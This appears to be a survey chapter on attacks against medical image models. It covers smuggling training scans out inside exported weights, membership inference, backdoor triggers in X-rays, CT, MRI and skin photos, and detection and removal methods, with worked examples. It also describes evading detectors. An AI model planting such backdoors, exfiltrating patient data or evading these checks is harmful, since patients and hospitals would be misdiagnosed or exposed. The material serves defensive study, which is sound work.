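In *Transpose Attack*, Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) objected that anyone who looked at this model's design would see the second branch. They instead trained a network with no second branch or stored codes to classify images when run forwards and reproduce training images when run backwards, using the same weights. The attacker exports what looks like an ordinary classifier, then reverses the order of its layers and retrieves each training image by its number. The attacker could be a user of a data lake, someone who has tampered with a software library, or the coordinator of a federated learning project, in which each hospital keeps its data and sends only model updates.

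One small network memorised all 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and another memorised about 21,000 photographs of 800 people. Image quality fell as the number of memorised images rose. Classification remained fairly accurate. Digit networks that had memorised 10,000 images still scored about 98 per cent, and CIFAR-10 networks that had memorised 3,000 photographs scored between 81 and 84 per cent.

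None of these images were medical. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) reports that in later experiments on medical data, the transpose attack worked on two-dimensional images but struggled to produce good ones at 512 by 512 pixels. The paper returns to compression and addresses the objection about the second branch. The attacker now trains the encoder and decoder outside the data lake on similar public scans and brings in only the encoder, perhaps presenting it as an ordinary pretrained model. The decoder stays outside, so the attacker only has to export a normal segmentation network with the codes hidden inside.

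An attacker who can't bring in an encoder can still train one inside the data owner's system. The copies are slightly sharper because the encoder has learned from the same scans it will compress, and the paper calls overfitting desirable in this case. The decoder must then be exported too, but the researchers cut it from 627 to 29 megabytes and found that the smaller one produced better images. Whether the encoder was brought in or trained inside, the stolen scans scored about 40 decibels for CT and 38 for brain MRI, and the segmentation results were good enough to show a data owner.

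The improvement since 2022 is mostly in file size:

| Method | Exported file with 100 liver CT scans | Exported file with 100 brain MRI scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZIP compression | 13,466 MB | 260 MB |
| 2022 method, full resolution | 2,800 MB | 692 MB |
| 2022 method, half resolution | 828 MB | not tested |
| 2025 method | under 500 MB | under 140 MB |

VGG16, a widely used image network, takes up 576 megabytes, so a file size limit that stopped the 2025 attack would also stop a lot of legitimate research. Both papers evaluated the stolen images using similarity scores and by training other networks on them. No radiologists were asked to read the images, but a copy can breach privacy even if a radiologist couldn't make a diagnosis from it.

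### What a data owner can do before a model leaves

As a defence, Song and colleagues suggested replacing the last digits of every weight with random ones. They also compared the distribution of weights in honest and malicious models, and found that two of their methods left visible traces while the method using artificial images left none. The 2022 medical paper discussed checks on file size and certified code but tested neither. The later papers tested defences, and the results depend heavily on how the attacker has stored the data.

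Adding a little random noise to all the weights is easy and defeats simple methods of hiding data in them. Amit and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.00000001 was enough to ruin data hidden in the digits of the weights, without affecting the model's normal task. The same noise did almost nothing to the transpose attack, and noise strong enough to stop that attack also severely damaged the classifier.

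The compression attack falls in between. Li and colleagues tested noise as a basic form of differential privacy, which aims to limit what a model reveals about any one person. The noise made the compact codes unreadable. The attacker can respond by storing a longer code that better withstands noise, and the images then survive about as much noise as the segmentation network can tolerate. But the longer codes take up 30 to 40 times as much space, so a model of about 626 megabytes could carry only 4 CT scans or 42 brain scans. Noise therefore limits the attacker to stealing a few patients' scans instead of a whole dataset, which helps the data owner but doesn't protect those patients.

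Another option, proposed in the 2025 paper, is for the data owner to review the code and the loss function, train the model for longer on its official task, and raise an alarm if any weight fails to change. Li and colleagues expect this procedure to catch most attacks, including the transpose attack. The earlier experiments by Amit and colleagues suggest that the extra training would not be enough by itself. Five more passes through the data badly damaged the memorised images in convolutional networks, but left them intact in fully connected networks and in transformers, a newer design now common in imaging. For those two designs, the procedure depends on a reviewer spotting the second task in the code, which an attacker can make hard to read.

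Amit and colleagues also built a detector for their own attack. It runs a suspect model backwards and searches for an input that makes it produce something like the average training image. Such an input is easy to find if the model has memorised images and very hard to find if it hasn't. In 20 trials on clean and malicious versions of five models, the detector had an AUROC of 1.0 for four models and 0.95 for the other. It works only if the attacker has stored many images and the model runs in reverse, so it would not find an encoder's codes stored among the weights of a normal network.

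### Memorisation without an attacker

Honest training can also leave traces of individual patients in a model. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a patient's record tries to determine whether it was in the training set. This can harm the patient even though the attacker gets no new image from the model. For example, if a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, membership reveals the diagnosis. Song and colleagues note that these attacks work best on models that perform much better on their training data than on new data, so ordinary overfitting makes the problem worse.

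An attack's average success rate can hide how exposed some patients are. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 patients' records from the training set and 1,000 from elsewhere. The attack labels 100 of the first group and one of the second as members of the training set, and the rest as non-members. It is right 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin, but 99 per cent of the records it labels as members really were in the training set. A hospital that looked only at the 55 per cent would overlook the 100 patients whose records were correctly identified.

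A result like this is a privacy problem but not evidence of sabotage, since a model can leak membership even when everyone who trained it was honest. Evidence of theft would be something the official task doesn't need, such as unexplained entries in the weight file, a large batch of artificial training images, or a loss term that nobody on the project can account for.

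## Finding poisoned data and hidden triggers, 2018 to 2026

Clean test images cannot reveal a trigger they don't contain, so detectors look for traces of the backdoor in the training data or in the network's weights. Researchers still commonly compare new attacks and defences with three methods from 2018 and 2019. All three require access to the network's internal calculations, but their other requirements differ:

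| Method | Needs the training data | Needs images known to be clean | What the defender must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes | No | The largest number of poisoned images to allow for |
| Activation clustering | Yes | No | How small or distinct a group must be to look suspicious |
| Neural Cleanse | No | Yes, with correct labels | How unusually small a possible trigger must be |

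### Spectral signatures

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation at that layer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network that relies on a trigger will amplify it in its later layers. The representations of poisoned images should then be far from those of clean images with the same label.

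The defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes the representations $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of all the images in one class. The method then gives each image an outlier score $\tau_i$:

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} r_i,\qquad v=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_i\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot u\big)^2,\qquad \tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average representation and $v$ is the direction in which the images vary most. The score is the squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many images from each class, starting with the highest-scoring, and trains a new network on the rest.

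In an invented example, ten X-rays are labeled "clear", but two of them show pneumonia and contain a trigger. The chosen layer produces only two numbers for each X-ray.

| X-rays | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Two honest | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Two honest | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Two honest | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| One poisoned | 4 | 11 | 64 |
| One poisoned | 6 | 11 | 64 |

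The two numbers average 5 and 3, with variances of 1 and 16.8. They are uncorrelated and the second varies more, so $v$ points along the second number. An honest X-ray with a second number of 0 scores $(0-3)^2=9$, and a poisoned one scores $(11-3)^2=64$. A defender who allows for two poisoned images removes three X-rays, both poisoned ones and one honest one.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones in one category. In nine of their 16 main experiments, one round of removal left no poisoned images. The worst result left 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work, because poisoned and clean images separate only in the representations that the network learns.

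The paper also proves that the method can separate the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. When 10 per cent of a class is poisoned, the averages must be about 8 standard deviations apart for the proof to apply. The bright-square attack on the invented pneumonia classifier puts 200 poisoned images among roughly 23,500 labelled "clear", a share of 0.85 per cent. This raises the required distance to about 27 standard deviations. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof is less reassuring when poison is rare.

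### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from a similar idea. A network may give an honest image and a poisoned one the same label for different reasons, and the difference should show in its last hidden layer. Their method reduces each image's representation at that layer to ten numbers, $z_i$, and splits each class into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, with averages $c_1$ and $c_2$:

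$$\min_{G_1,G_2}\;\sum_{k=1}^{2}\;\sum_{i\in G_k}\lVert z_i-c_k\rVert^2$$

This procedure, called k-means, always produces two groups, even in a class with no poisoned images. The defender therefore has to decide whether the smaller group is suspicious, and the paper offers three tests for this.

The quickest method is to compare the group sizes. Clean classes often split roughly in half, although two of the ten that the researchers examined split 70 to 30. When 15 per cent of a class was poisoned, the smaller group usually held about 15 per cent of the images.

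Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. For each image, $a$ is the average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is the average distance to the other group. The image's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the defender averages these scores over the class. In the experiments, clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09.

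The most reliable test also required the most computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspicious group and uses it to classify that group. Correctly labeled images mostly keep their original label, whereas pneumonia images falsely labeled "clear" should be classified as pneumonia. The test divides the number of images that keep their label by the number that move to the most common other class. This ratio was at least 3.5 for every clean group and at most 0.13 for every poisoned one.

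In a set of handwritten digits with 10 per cent poisoning, the method correctly classified 99.97 per cent of images as poisoned or clean, compared with only 58.6 per cent when the raw pixels were clustered. Results were also close to perfect for traffic signs and film reviews. However, at least 10 per cent of the target class was poisoned in all these experiments, more than ten times the share in the X-ray example.

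Chen and colleagues also suggest showing a reviewer a mosaic of the images in each group. In their traffic-sign data, the suspicious group was labelled as speed limits but visibly consisted of stop signs with Post-it notes. A radiologist could check a group of X-rays the same way if the trigger or the disease was visible.

Other researchers found a less clear separation between clean and triggered data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers that its detectors had found in ordinary networks. Silhouette scores overlapped between clean sets and sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, may not separate well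 from clean data.

### Neural Cleanse

A hospital that downloads a model usually has no training set to examine. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), proposed searching the model itself for a possible trigger. In a backdoored model, one small pattern should move almost any image into the attacker's chosen class, while moving images into other classes should take larger changes.

The search uses a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 for none to 1 for all. For a possible target class $t$, it solves

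$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X} L\big(f((1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lvert m\rvert$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean images and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the pattern. The first term rewards changing the model's answer to $t$, and the second penalizes large patterns. The code adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99 per cent of the images, and repeats the search for every class.

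The defender then looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. If $s_t$ is the size of the pattern for class $t$, its anomaly index is

$$A_t=\frac{\lvert s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)\rvert}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}\big(\lvert s-\operatorname{median}(s)\rvert\big)}$$

An index above 2 for an unusually small pattern counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose an X-ray model has five possible diagnoses and the search finds patterns of 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, which the index multiplies by 1.48 to get 14.8. The smallest pattern is 80 pixels below the median, so its index is $80/14.8$, or 5.4.

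This comparison cannot work for a model with only two classes. If the patterns measure 100 and 20 pixels, the median is 60 and both are 40 away from it. Both get an index of $1/1.4826$, or 0.67, as would any other two different sizes. The pneumonia classifier would therefore always pass. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, addressed this problem with a statistic called expected transferability. They report that one threshold worked across different image collections, attacks and search methods, and that they needed neither the training set nor a backdoor-free model for comparison.

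With more classes, Neural Cleanse performed well on the attacks available in 2019. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and all the matching clean networks were below 2. In two of the backdoored networks, the method also flagged classes that the attacker had not targeted, including 23 of the 1,283 people in one face-recognition model.

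The search can miss large triggers. In traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the attacked class no longer stood out when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14. The standard search can also miss a trigger that works only on images from certain classes, although the researchers found one such backdoor by searching every pair of classes separately. The standard search took 5.2 hours for the model that recognizes 1,283 people, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unlikely classes early.

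### Testing two detectors on chest X-rays

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, Tamang tested whether the two methods that examine training data work better together. The experiments used PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection with 4,708 training X-rays reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, and the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Tamang added a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the training images and changed their labels to one target class, which for the X-rays meant labelling pneumonia as normal. Tamang trained five networks at each rate and another five on clean data, using different random seeds.

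The fused score for image $i$ is

$$g_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat s_i+\tfrac{1}{2}\,f_i$$

$\hat s_i$ is the image's spectral score, converted to a rank between 0 and 1 within its class. $f_i$ is 1 if activation clustering puts the image in the smaller group and that group makes up at most 35 per cent of the class, and 0 otherwise.

| Data and share poisoned | Attack success rate | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Activation clustering, share of poison found | Fused score, AUROC |
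|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs, 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs, 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs, 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the fused score did better than spectral signatures alone, but most of that gain comes from how the study calculates the ranks. Every class has images ranked near 1, including the pneumonia class, which contains no poison. At 10 per cent poisoning, even a detector that ranked every poisoned X-ray above every clean one in its class would reach an AUROC of only about 0.90 over the whole collection, close to the measured 0.894.

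The study also doesn't show that fusion improves on activation clustering. Every image that clustering flags gets a fused score of at least 0.5, and every other image gets at most 0.5, so the spectral ranks only sort images within those two groups. At 10 per cent poisoning, clustering flagged no unpoisoned X-rays. Its yes-or-no flags have an AUROC of about 0.998 if ties count as half, compared with 0.996 for the fused score. Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flagged an image only if both methods did. In one run at 5 per cent poisoning, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned X-rays with no false alarms, while the stricter rule found only 145.

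Both detectors failed on the photographs at 10 per cent poisoning, even though the backdoor worked 97.2 per cent of the time. The target class had 5,000 honest photographs and 5,000 poisoned ones, so half of it was poisoned. That is above the 35 per cent limit, which probably explains why clustering flagged nothing. Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the formula suggests a likely reason. When the two groups are equally large, the average lies halfway between them, so honest and poisoned images are about equally far from it and get similar scores.

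The good results on X-rays come from tests that used tiny images, false labels and a fixed bright square as the trigger. Tamang did not test attacks designed to avoid either detector.

### Attackers who know the detector

All three methods depend on poisoned examples being detectably different from clean ones. Spectral signatures works only if they lie far from the class average, activation clustering only if they form a recognisable group, and Neural Cleanse only if the trigger is unusually small. An attacker who knows which method the defender uses can try to remove that difference.

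In the example with ten X-rays, the poisoned images stood out because their second number was 11. Suppose the attacker finds a trigger that makes this number 2, a value that some clean images also have. The second number now has a variance of only 0.96, so the main direction switches to the first number, and all ten X-rays score 1.

Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker who can alter only the data would find it hard to evade their detection method. The attacker would have to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside a network that the defender has yet to train, while ensuring that the backdoor still works on new images. They saw no obvious way to do this but called for more research. In the 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that make the network represent triggered images in the same region as clean ones, or that spread the signal across several layers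 so that no single layer shows much of it. Triggers that change from image to image also make Neural Cleanse less effective.

Defenders have improved their methods too. SPECTRE, a 2021 successor to spectral signatures, estimates how clean images normally vary and rescales the representations so that this variation is equal in every direction, which makes a small shift caused by poisoned data easier to see. Abbasi and colleagues say it can separate poisoned examples in some cases where spectral signatures fail. However, researchers have proved that a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no practical test will find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that detection and removal remain difficult and that developers need defences at every stage of the supply chain.

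### How many clean scans a hospital would lose

False alarms matter even if nobody has attacked the data. In Tamang's tests on clean data, activation clustering flagged none of the X-rays in five runs. On the photographs, it flagged none in three runs, but 1,731 (3.46 per cent) and 1,499 (3.00 per cent) of the 50,000 in the other two. The runs on each dataset differed only in their random seed.

At those rates, the invented company would lose 1,211 or 1,050 clean scans from its 35,000 training X-rays. The next table assumes that 200 of the 35,000 X-rays are poisoned and that the detector finds all of them.

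| False alarm rate | Clean scans flagged | Share of flagged scans that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35 | 85% |
| 1% | 348 | 36% |
| 3.00% | 1,044 | 16% |
| 3.46% | 1,204 | 14% |

At a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, a radiologist spending one minute on each flagged scan would need nearly 21 hours to check them all, and about five out of six of those scans would be clean.

Spectral signatures removes images from every class, whether or not the class contains poison. A company that allowed for 5 per cent poisoning in each class would discard 7.5 per cent of its data, or 2,625 X-rays. Even if the company knew that the limit should be 200 images, it would remove 300 from each of the two classes and lose at least 400 clean scans.

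The lost scans may also have something in common. Tamang suggests that the false alarms could come from natural subgroups within a class, though the study did not test this. In a hospital, a subgroup might be children, patients with a rare form of pneumonia, or the sickest patients, whom staff X-ray with a portable machine. If 700 of the 35,000 scans came from that machine and the detector flagged all of them, deleting them would remove only 2 per cent of the data but leave the model with no scans from portable machines. Subgroups do not always prevent clustering from working. When Chen and colleagues combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, it still separated the poisoned images almost perfectly. But it split the clean version of that class 70 to 30, and a rule like Tamang's, which treats any group of up to 35 per cent as suspicious, would have flagged the smaller part.

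Reviewing the flagged scans against the hospital's original records is safer than deleting them automatically. Automatic deletion makes sense only if the company can do without those scans and has checked which patients they came from.

### What a buyer can check

A hospital that receives only a finished model cannot use spectral signatures or activation clustering as intended, because both need the training set. It could ask the manufacturer for its results from these methods, including how many images it flagged and what it did with them. Those results would be little help against a dishonest manufacturer, and they would not reveal whether an attacker had edited the weights after training.

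If the hospital has the weights and some correctly labelled X-rays, it can run a trigger search, using a method such as Xiang's if the model has only two classes. If the result is suspicious, the hospital can add the recovered pattern to new X-rays and see whether the answers change. A change would confirm a weakness but wouldn't prove sabotage, because honestly trained networks can also have patterns that change their answers. A normal result rules out only the kinds of trigger that the search can find.

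A hospital that can only submit images and read the answers can still check incoming scans. STRIP, a method Abbasi and colleagues describe, blends each new image with others and checks whether the answer stays the same. The answer changes for most images, but a strong trigger can force the same one every time. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer, are another option. These checks can help only when a triggered image arrives, and they raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues built a filter from the triggers they had recovered and set it to stop 5 per cent of clean images. It missed fewer than 2 per cent of triggered images for four of their models but 28.5 per cent for another. At that setting, a department taking 200 X-rays a day would have to examine about ten clean ones by hand.

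None of these tools is designed to detect patient records stored in the weights, and they may also miss sabotage that uses correct labels. If an analyst adds faint stripes to a third of the pneumonia X-rays, activation clustering might separate the striped images. But because those images do show pneumonia, a network trained without them could still label most of them correctly, and the retraining test would then wrongly classify them as clean.

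A buyer who finds a trigger may be able to remove the backdoor. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, the researchers pasted the recovered pattern onto a fifth of the images in a small training sample, kept the correct labels and retrained the model on that sample. The attack success rate fell to 6.7 per cent or less in all six models, and accuracy dropped by at most 3.6 points. Retraining on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93 per cent in the four models with BadNets-style backdoors, so a hospital shouldn't expect routine fine-tuning on its patients' data to remove a backdoor. Either kind of retraining also changes the weights, so the hospital would have to test the model again.

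## Backdoors in scans, patient records and shared hospital training, 2020 to 2026

The early backdoor experiments used handwritten digits, faces and road signs. Researchers have since repeated them on X-rays, CT and MRI scans, skin photographs and intensive care records, and in projects where several hospitals train one model together. They used public or research datasets and trained the models themselves, so none of these experiments tested a product in clinical use. Most of the backdoors worked once an input containing the trigger reached the model, but getting the trigger onto a real patient's scan is often harder.

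### A black square on chest X-rays

In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues trained a network to recognise 14 diseases, using the same National Institutes of Health X-rays as Zech and colleagues. One X-ray can show several diseases, so each image has 14 yes-or-no labels. The researchers put a small black square on 40 per cent of the training images and labelled those images as showing one chosen disease and none of the other 13. The attacker in their scenario can alter the training data but has no part in the training.

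With a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.85 on clean images, the same as control networks without a backdoor. On triggered images they reached 1.00 when the researchers scored them against the attacker's labels. This score is easier to reach than it may seem, because the attacker assigns every triggered image the same 14 labels and the network only has to score the chosen disease above the other 13. When measured against the patients' real diseases, the AUROC on triggered images was between 0.54 and 0.70, depending on how long the network had trained.

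Nwadike and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the network gave the chosen disease a probability of at least 0.6 in a patient who didn't have it. The success rate reached 99.9 per cent, but the rate for the control networks also peaked at 57 per cent during training. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, the gap was wider, at 99.8 per cent against 27 per cent for the controls. The attack also worked when the square's position varied from image to image. Triggers of one or four pixels worked well only at some stages of training.

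Poisoning 40 per cent of the invented company's 35,000 training X-rays would mean 14,000 poisoned images, and anyone who counted the diagnoses would see that one disease had become unusually common. Tamang later needed to poison only 1 per cent, though with much smaller images and only two classes.

The AUROC for the whole test set still reached 0.85 when one test image in 1,000 contained the trigger, but it was at most 0.66 when half the images did.

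An attacker would have to edit the image file to use this backdoor. Dense objects look white on an ordinary X-ray, so nothing a patient could wear would leave a black square. A white square is more plausible, since radiographers already place small lead letters beside patients to mark left and right. Nwadike and colleagues suggest fraud as a motive and cite an estimate that it accounts for 3 to 15 per cent of US health spending, but that figure covers all healthcare fraud, most of which needs no AI. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a review of attacks on medical AI, that insurers and similar organisations may have the most money to gain but usually have little access to the models. These organisations would probably need help from somebody inside a hospital or a supplier.

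### Triggers for outlining and locating disease

Many medical models do more than name a disease. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as kidney, tumour or background, and a detection model draws boxes around the things it finds. A visible square is less suitable as a trigger for attacking these models because it covers some of the pixels they have to label. Warping the image has a similar problem because it moves a tumour's edge away from the edge marked in the label.

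Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, designed a trigger that leaves those edges in place. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. Slow waves carry broad shading and fast ones carry fine detail. The attacker mixes the slow-wave amplitudes of the scan with those of an unrelated photograph:

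$$A_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{scan}}+\alpha\,A_{\text{photo}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the trigger. The fast waves and all the phases don't change, so the anatomy stays in place and only the broad shading shifts slightly.

The researchers tried this on three public collections. In the training data, they poisoned 10 per cent of the skin lesion images to make a classifier label any of eight types of lesion as actinic keratosis (a rough, scaly patch caused by sun damage), 30 per cent of the CT data to make a segmentation model label kidney tumours as healthy kidney, and 20 per cent of the endoscopy video data to make a detection model label artefacts, such as reflections, as surgical instruments.

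| Trigger | Success on skin lesions | Success on kidney tumour pixels | Success on endoscopy artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 99.9% | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Faint photograph laid over the image | 99.9% | 67.6% | 16.3% |
| Warping | 99.4% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Low-frequency change | 99.5% | 71.4% | 16.6% |

The paper presents one method for all three tasks, but the attack on detection mostly failed. The method's lead over the faint photograph on kidney tumours is also uncertain, because results varied by about 5 percentage points between repetitions. The attack did clearly damage the outlines, as measured by intersection over union, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent and shows how closely two outlines agree. For tumours, the backdoored model scored 54.5 per cent on clean scans and 21.0 per cent on triggered ones. A model trained without the backdoor scored 56.2 per cent on clean scans,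 so a developer would have had little reason to suspect the backdoored one.

Some of the mistakes counted in the 71.4 per cent would have occurred without an attack, since a model without a backdoor also mistakes tumour for kidney. The warping trigger gives a rough idea of how many, because it scored 21.7 per cent while reducing the tumour overlap only from 53.1 to 49.8 per cent.

Feng and colleagues then tested several defences on the skin-lesion models. Neural Cleanse gave the white square an anomaly index of 2.56, above its warning level of 2, but gave the low-frequency trigger only 1.26. STRIP detected the white square and the faint photograph but missed the other two triggers. Removing the 40 per cent of neurons least active on clean images cut the white square's success rate to below 10 per cent, but the low-frequency trigger still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after the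 researchers had removed 80 per cent. They did not test spectral signatures or activation clustering, which might have done better because 10 per cent of the images were poisoned and falsely labelled.

In an ordinarily poisoned model, other photographs used in the same way as the trigger also set off the backdoor 83 per cent of the time, so a defender testing the model wouldn't need to guess the exact photograph. The researchers reduced this to 7 per cent by including correctly labelled images altered with other photographs, but that leaves more altered images in the training set for somebody to find. Stronger versions of the trigger also left odd shading on the CT scans.

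To make this change, the attacker would need software that alters each chosen scan between the scanner and the model, perhaps on the hospital's image archive, because no object placed on a patient would produce it.

### Starting with the scanner's raw measurements

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs an image from those measurements. A small change to the measurements can spread across the whole image as streaks or noise, which makes it hard to hide a trigger in them. Yang, Chen and colleagues presented a way around this in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, a 2024 paper at the medical imaging conference MICCAI. They first trained a model without a backdoor, then used it to calculate which changes to the measurements would affect the diagnosis and which would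 visibly damage the image. They chose a trigger that balanced the two effects.

The model classified CT images as COVID-19 or normal. The trigger succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean data was 99.2 per cent, against 99.8 per cent for a model without the backdoor. The reconstructed images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels, a typical error of about 0.8 per cent of the brightness range. A white square added to the measurements worked about as often but reduced the ratio to 16 decibels, an error of about 16 per cent, which a radiologist would almost certainly notice. The trigger needed a minimum strength to work, and at a tenth of the chosen level it succeeded only 2.7 per cent of the time.

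The data came from 160 people, and the researchers split it at random by image, so slices from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. This may explain why even the model without the backdoor was almost perfect. The researchers tested no defences, so it is unknown whether ordinary noise reduction or a different reconstruction method would destroy the trigger.

Yang and colleagues say that a hacker needs only to reach the scanner or the connection that carries its data. That access is enough to use an existing backdoor, but creating one also requires putting poisoned examples with the attacker's labels in the training set, and choosing this trigger requires a similar model and training data. A corrupt supplier who maintains the scanners and also helps to collect the training data might be able to do all of this, but a lone intruder would find it much harder. The experiments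 used a public dataset rather than a working scanner.

### Empty backgrounds and pen marks

Medical images have regular features that an attacker can exploit. In a brain MRI, for instance, the area around the head is normally black. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, changed the value of every black pixel from 0 to 1, a difference nobody would see. They did this to tumour-free slices making up 10 per cent of the data, and labelled those slices as showing a tumour. Networks of three designs then classified every test slice containing the trigger as showing a tumour, while their validation accuracy stayed between 98 and 99 per cent.

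A second MRI experiment used Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, to shift pixels by up to ten places. The attack succeeded on 96 per cent of test images, and overall accuracy was 97 per cent. People can see this distortion more easily than the change in the background.

For skin lesions, the researchers used photographs that already contained pen marks, which doctors draw to find a lesion again. They found 335 such photographs, 294 of which showed benign lesions, and labelled all 335 malignant. These made up 10 per cent of the malignant class, or 5 per cent of the full set of 6,700. The network labelled 96 per cent of marked test images malignant. The researchers set aside a tenth of the data for testing, so this figure probably comes from only about 34 photographs.

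Pen marks are the most practical of these triggers because a clinician or patient can draw one before the photograph is taken, without access to a computer. A mark can also set off the backdoor by accident. If a dermatologist circles a harmless mole, the model classifies it as cancer and the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Nikulins and colleagues did not draw new marks on anyone, and all their images of marked lesions came from the existing collection.

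A simple way to remove the background trigger is to set everything outside the patient to 0. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues did this for an unrelated reason when preparing brain MRI scans for *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (2026). It is more reliable than rescaling each image so that its darkest value becomes 0, which Nikulins and colleagues warn can also erase the trigger, because an attacker who expects the rescaling can get round it. A developer would have to set the background to 0 in the training data and in every new scan the system analyses.

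### Heat maps as a detector

If a heat map highlights a corner of a chest X-ray instead of the lungs, something is wrong. The best-known method for making these maps, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal feature maps, each of which records where the network has found a certain pattern:

$$H_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k a_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

$A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at position $(i,j)$. The factor $a_k$ is how much the score for the diagnosis would rise, on average, if pattern $k$ were stronger. Positions with a high $H_{ij}$ appear red.

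Nwadike and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to one example X-ray with and without the black square. The map highlighted the lungs on the clean version, and the highlighted area shifted towards the breastbone, where the square was, on the triggered version. Maps from a middle layer of the network located the square more precisely than maps from the last layer. The researchers call such explanations "indispensable", which is a strong conclusion from a single image. They acknowledge that they didn't study triggers in places where a doctor would expect the model to look. If the square were on top of a suspicious shadow, the map might look reasonable.

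Triggers that cover the whole image are harder to see with Grad-CAM. In Feng and colleagues' examples, it revealed the white square, the faint photograph and the warping, but its map for the low-frequency trigger resembled that of a model without a backdoor.

The choice of method also matters. Nikulins and colleagues compared Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained version, with two methods that work on individual pixels:

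$$\text{saliency}_i=\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|\qquad\qquad \text{input}\times\text{gradient}_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of a pixel and $s$ is the model's score. Saliency clearly highlighted the altered background in the MRI slices, while the other two methods highlighted other parts of the image. Judging by the formulas, the input-times-gradient method probably failed because it multiplies by the pixel's brightness. Even if the network depends on a background pixel with a value of 1, that pixel counts for very little next to brain tissue with a value in the hundreds.

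All three methods highlighted the pen marks. Results for the warped MRI slices were less stable, probably because the distortion covers the same brain tissue that the model uses for a genuine diagnosis. The researchers checked the maps by removing pixels from 25 test images for each trigger, in order of supposed importance, and measuring how the score changed. This check was flawed for the skin photographs, because they replaced the removed pixels with white and the network called a completely white image malignant with 100 per cent confidence.

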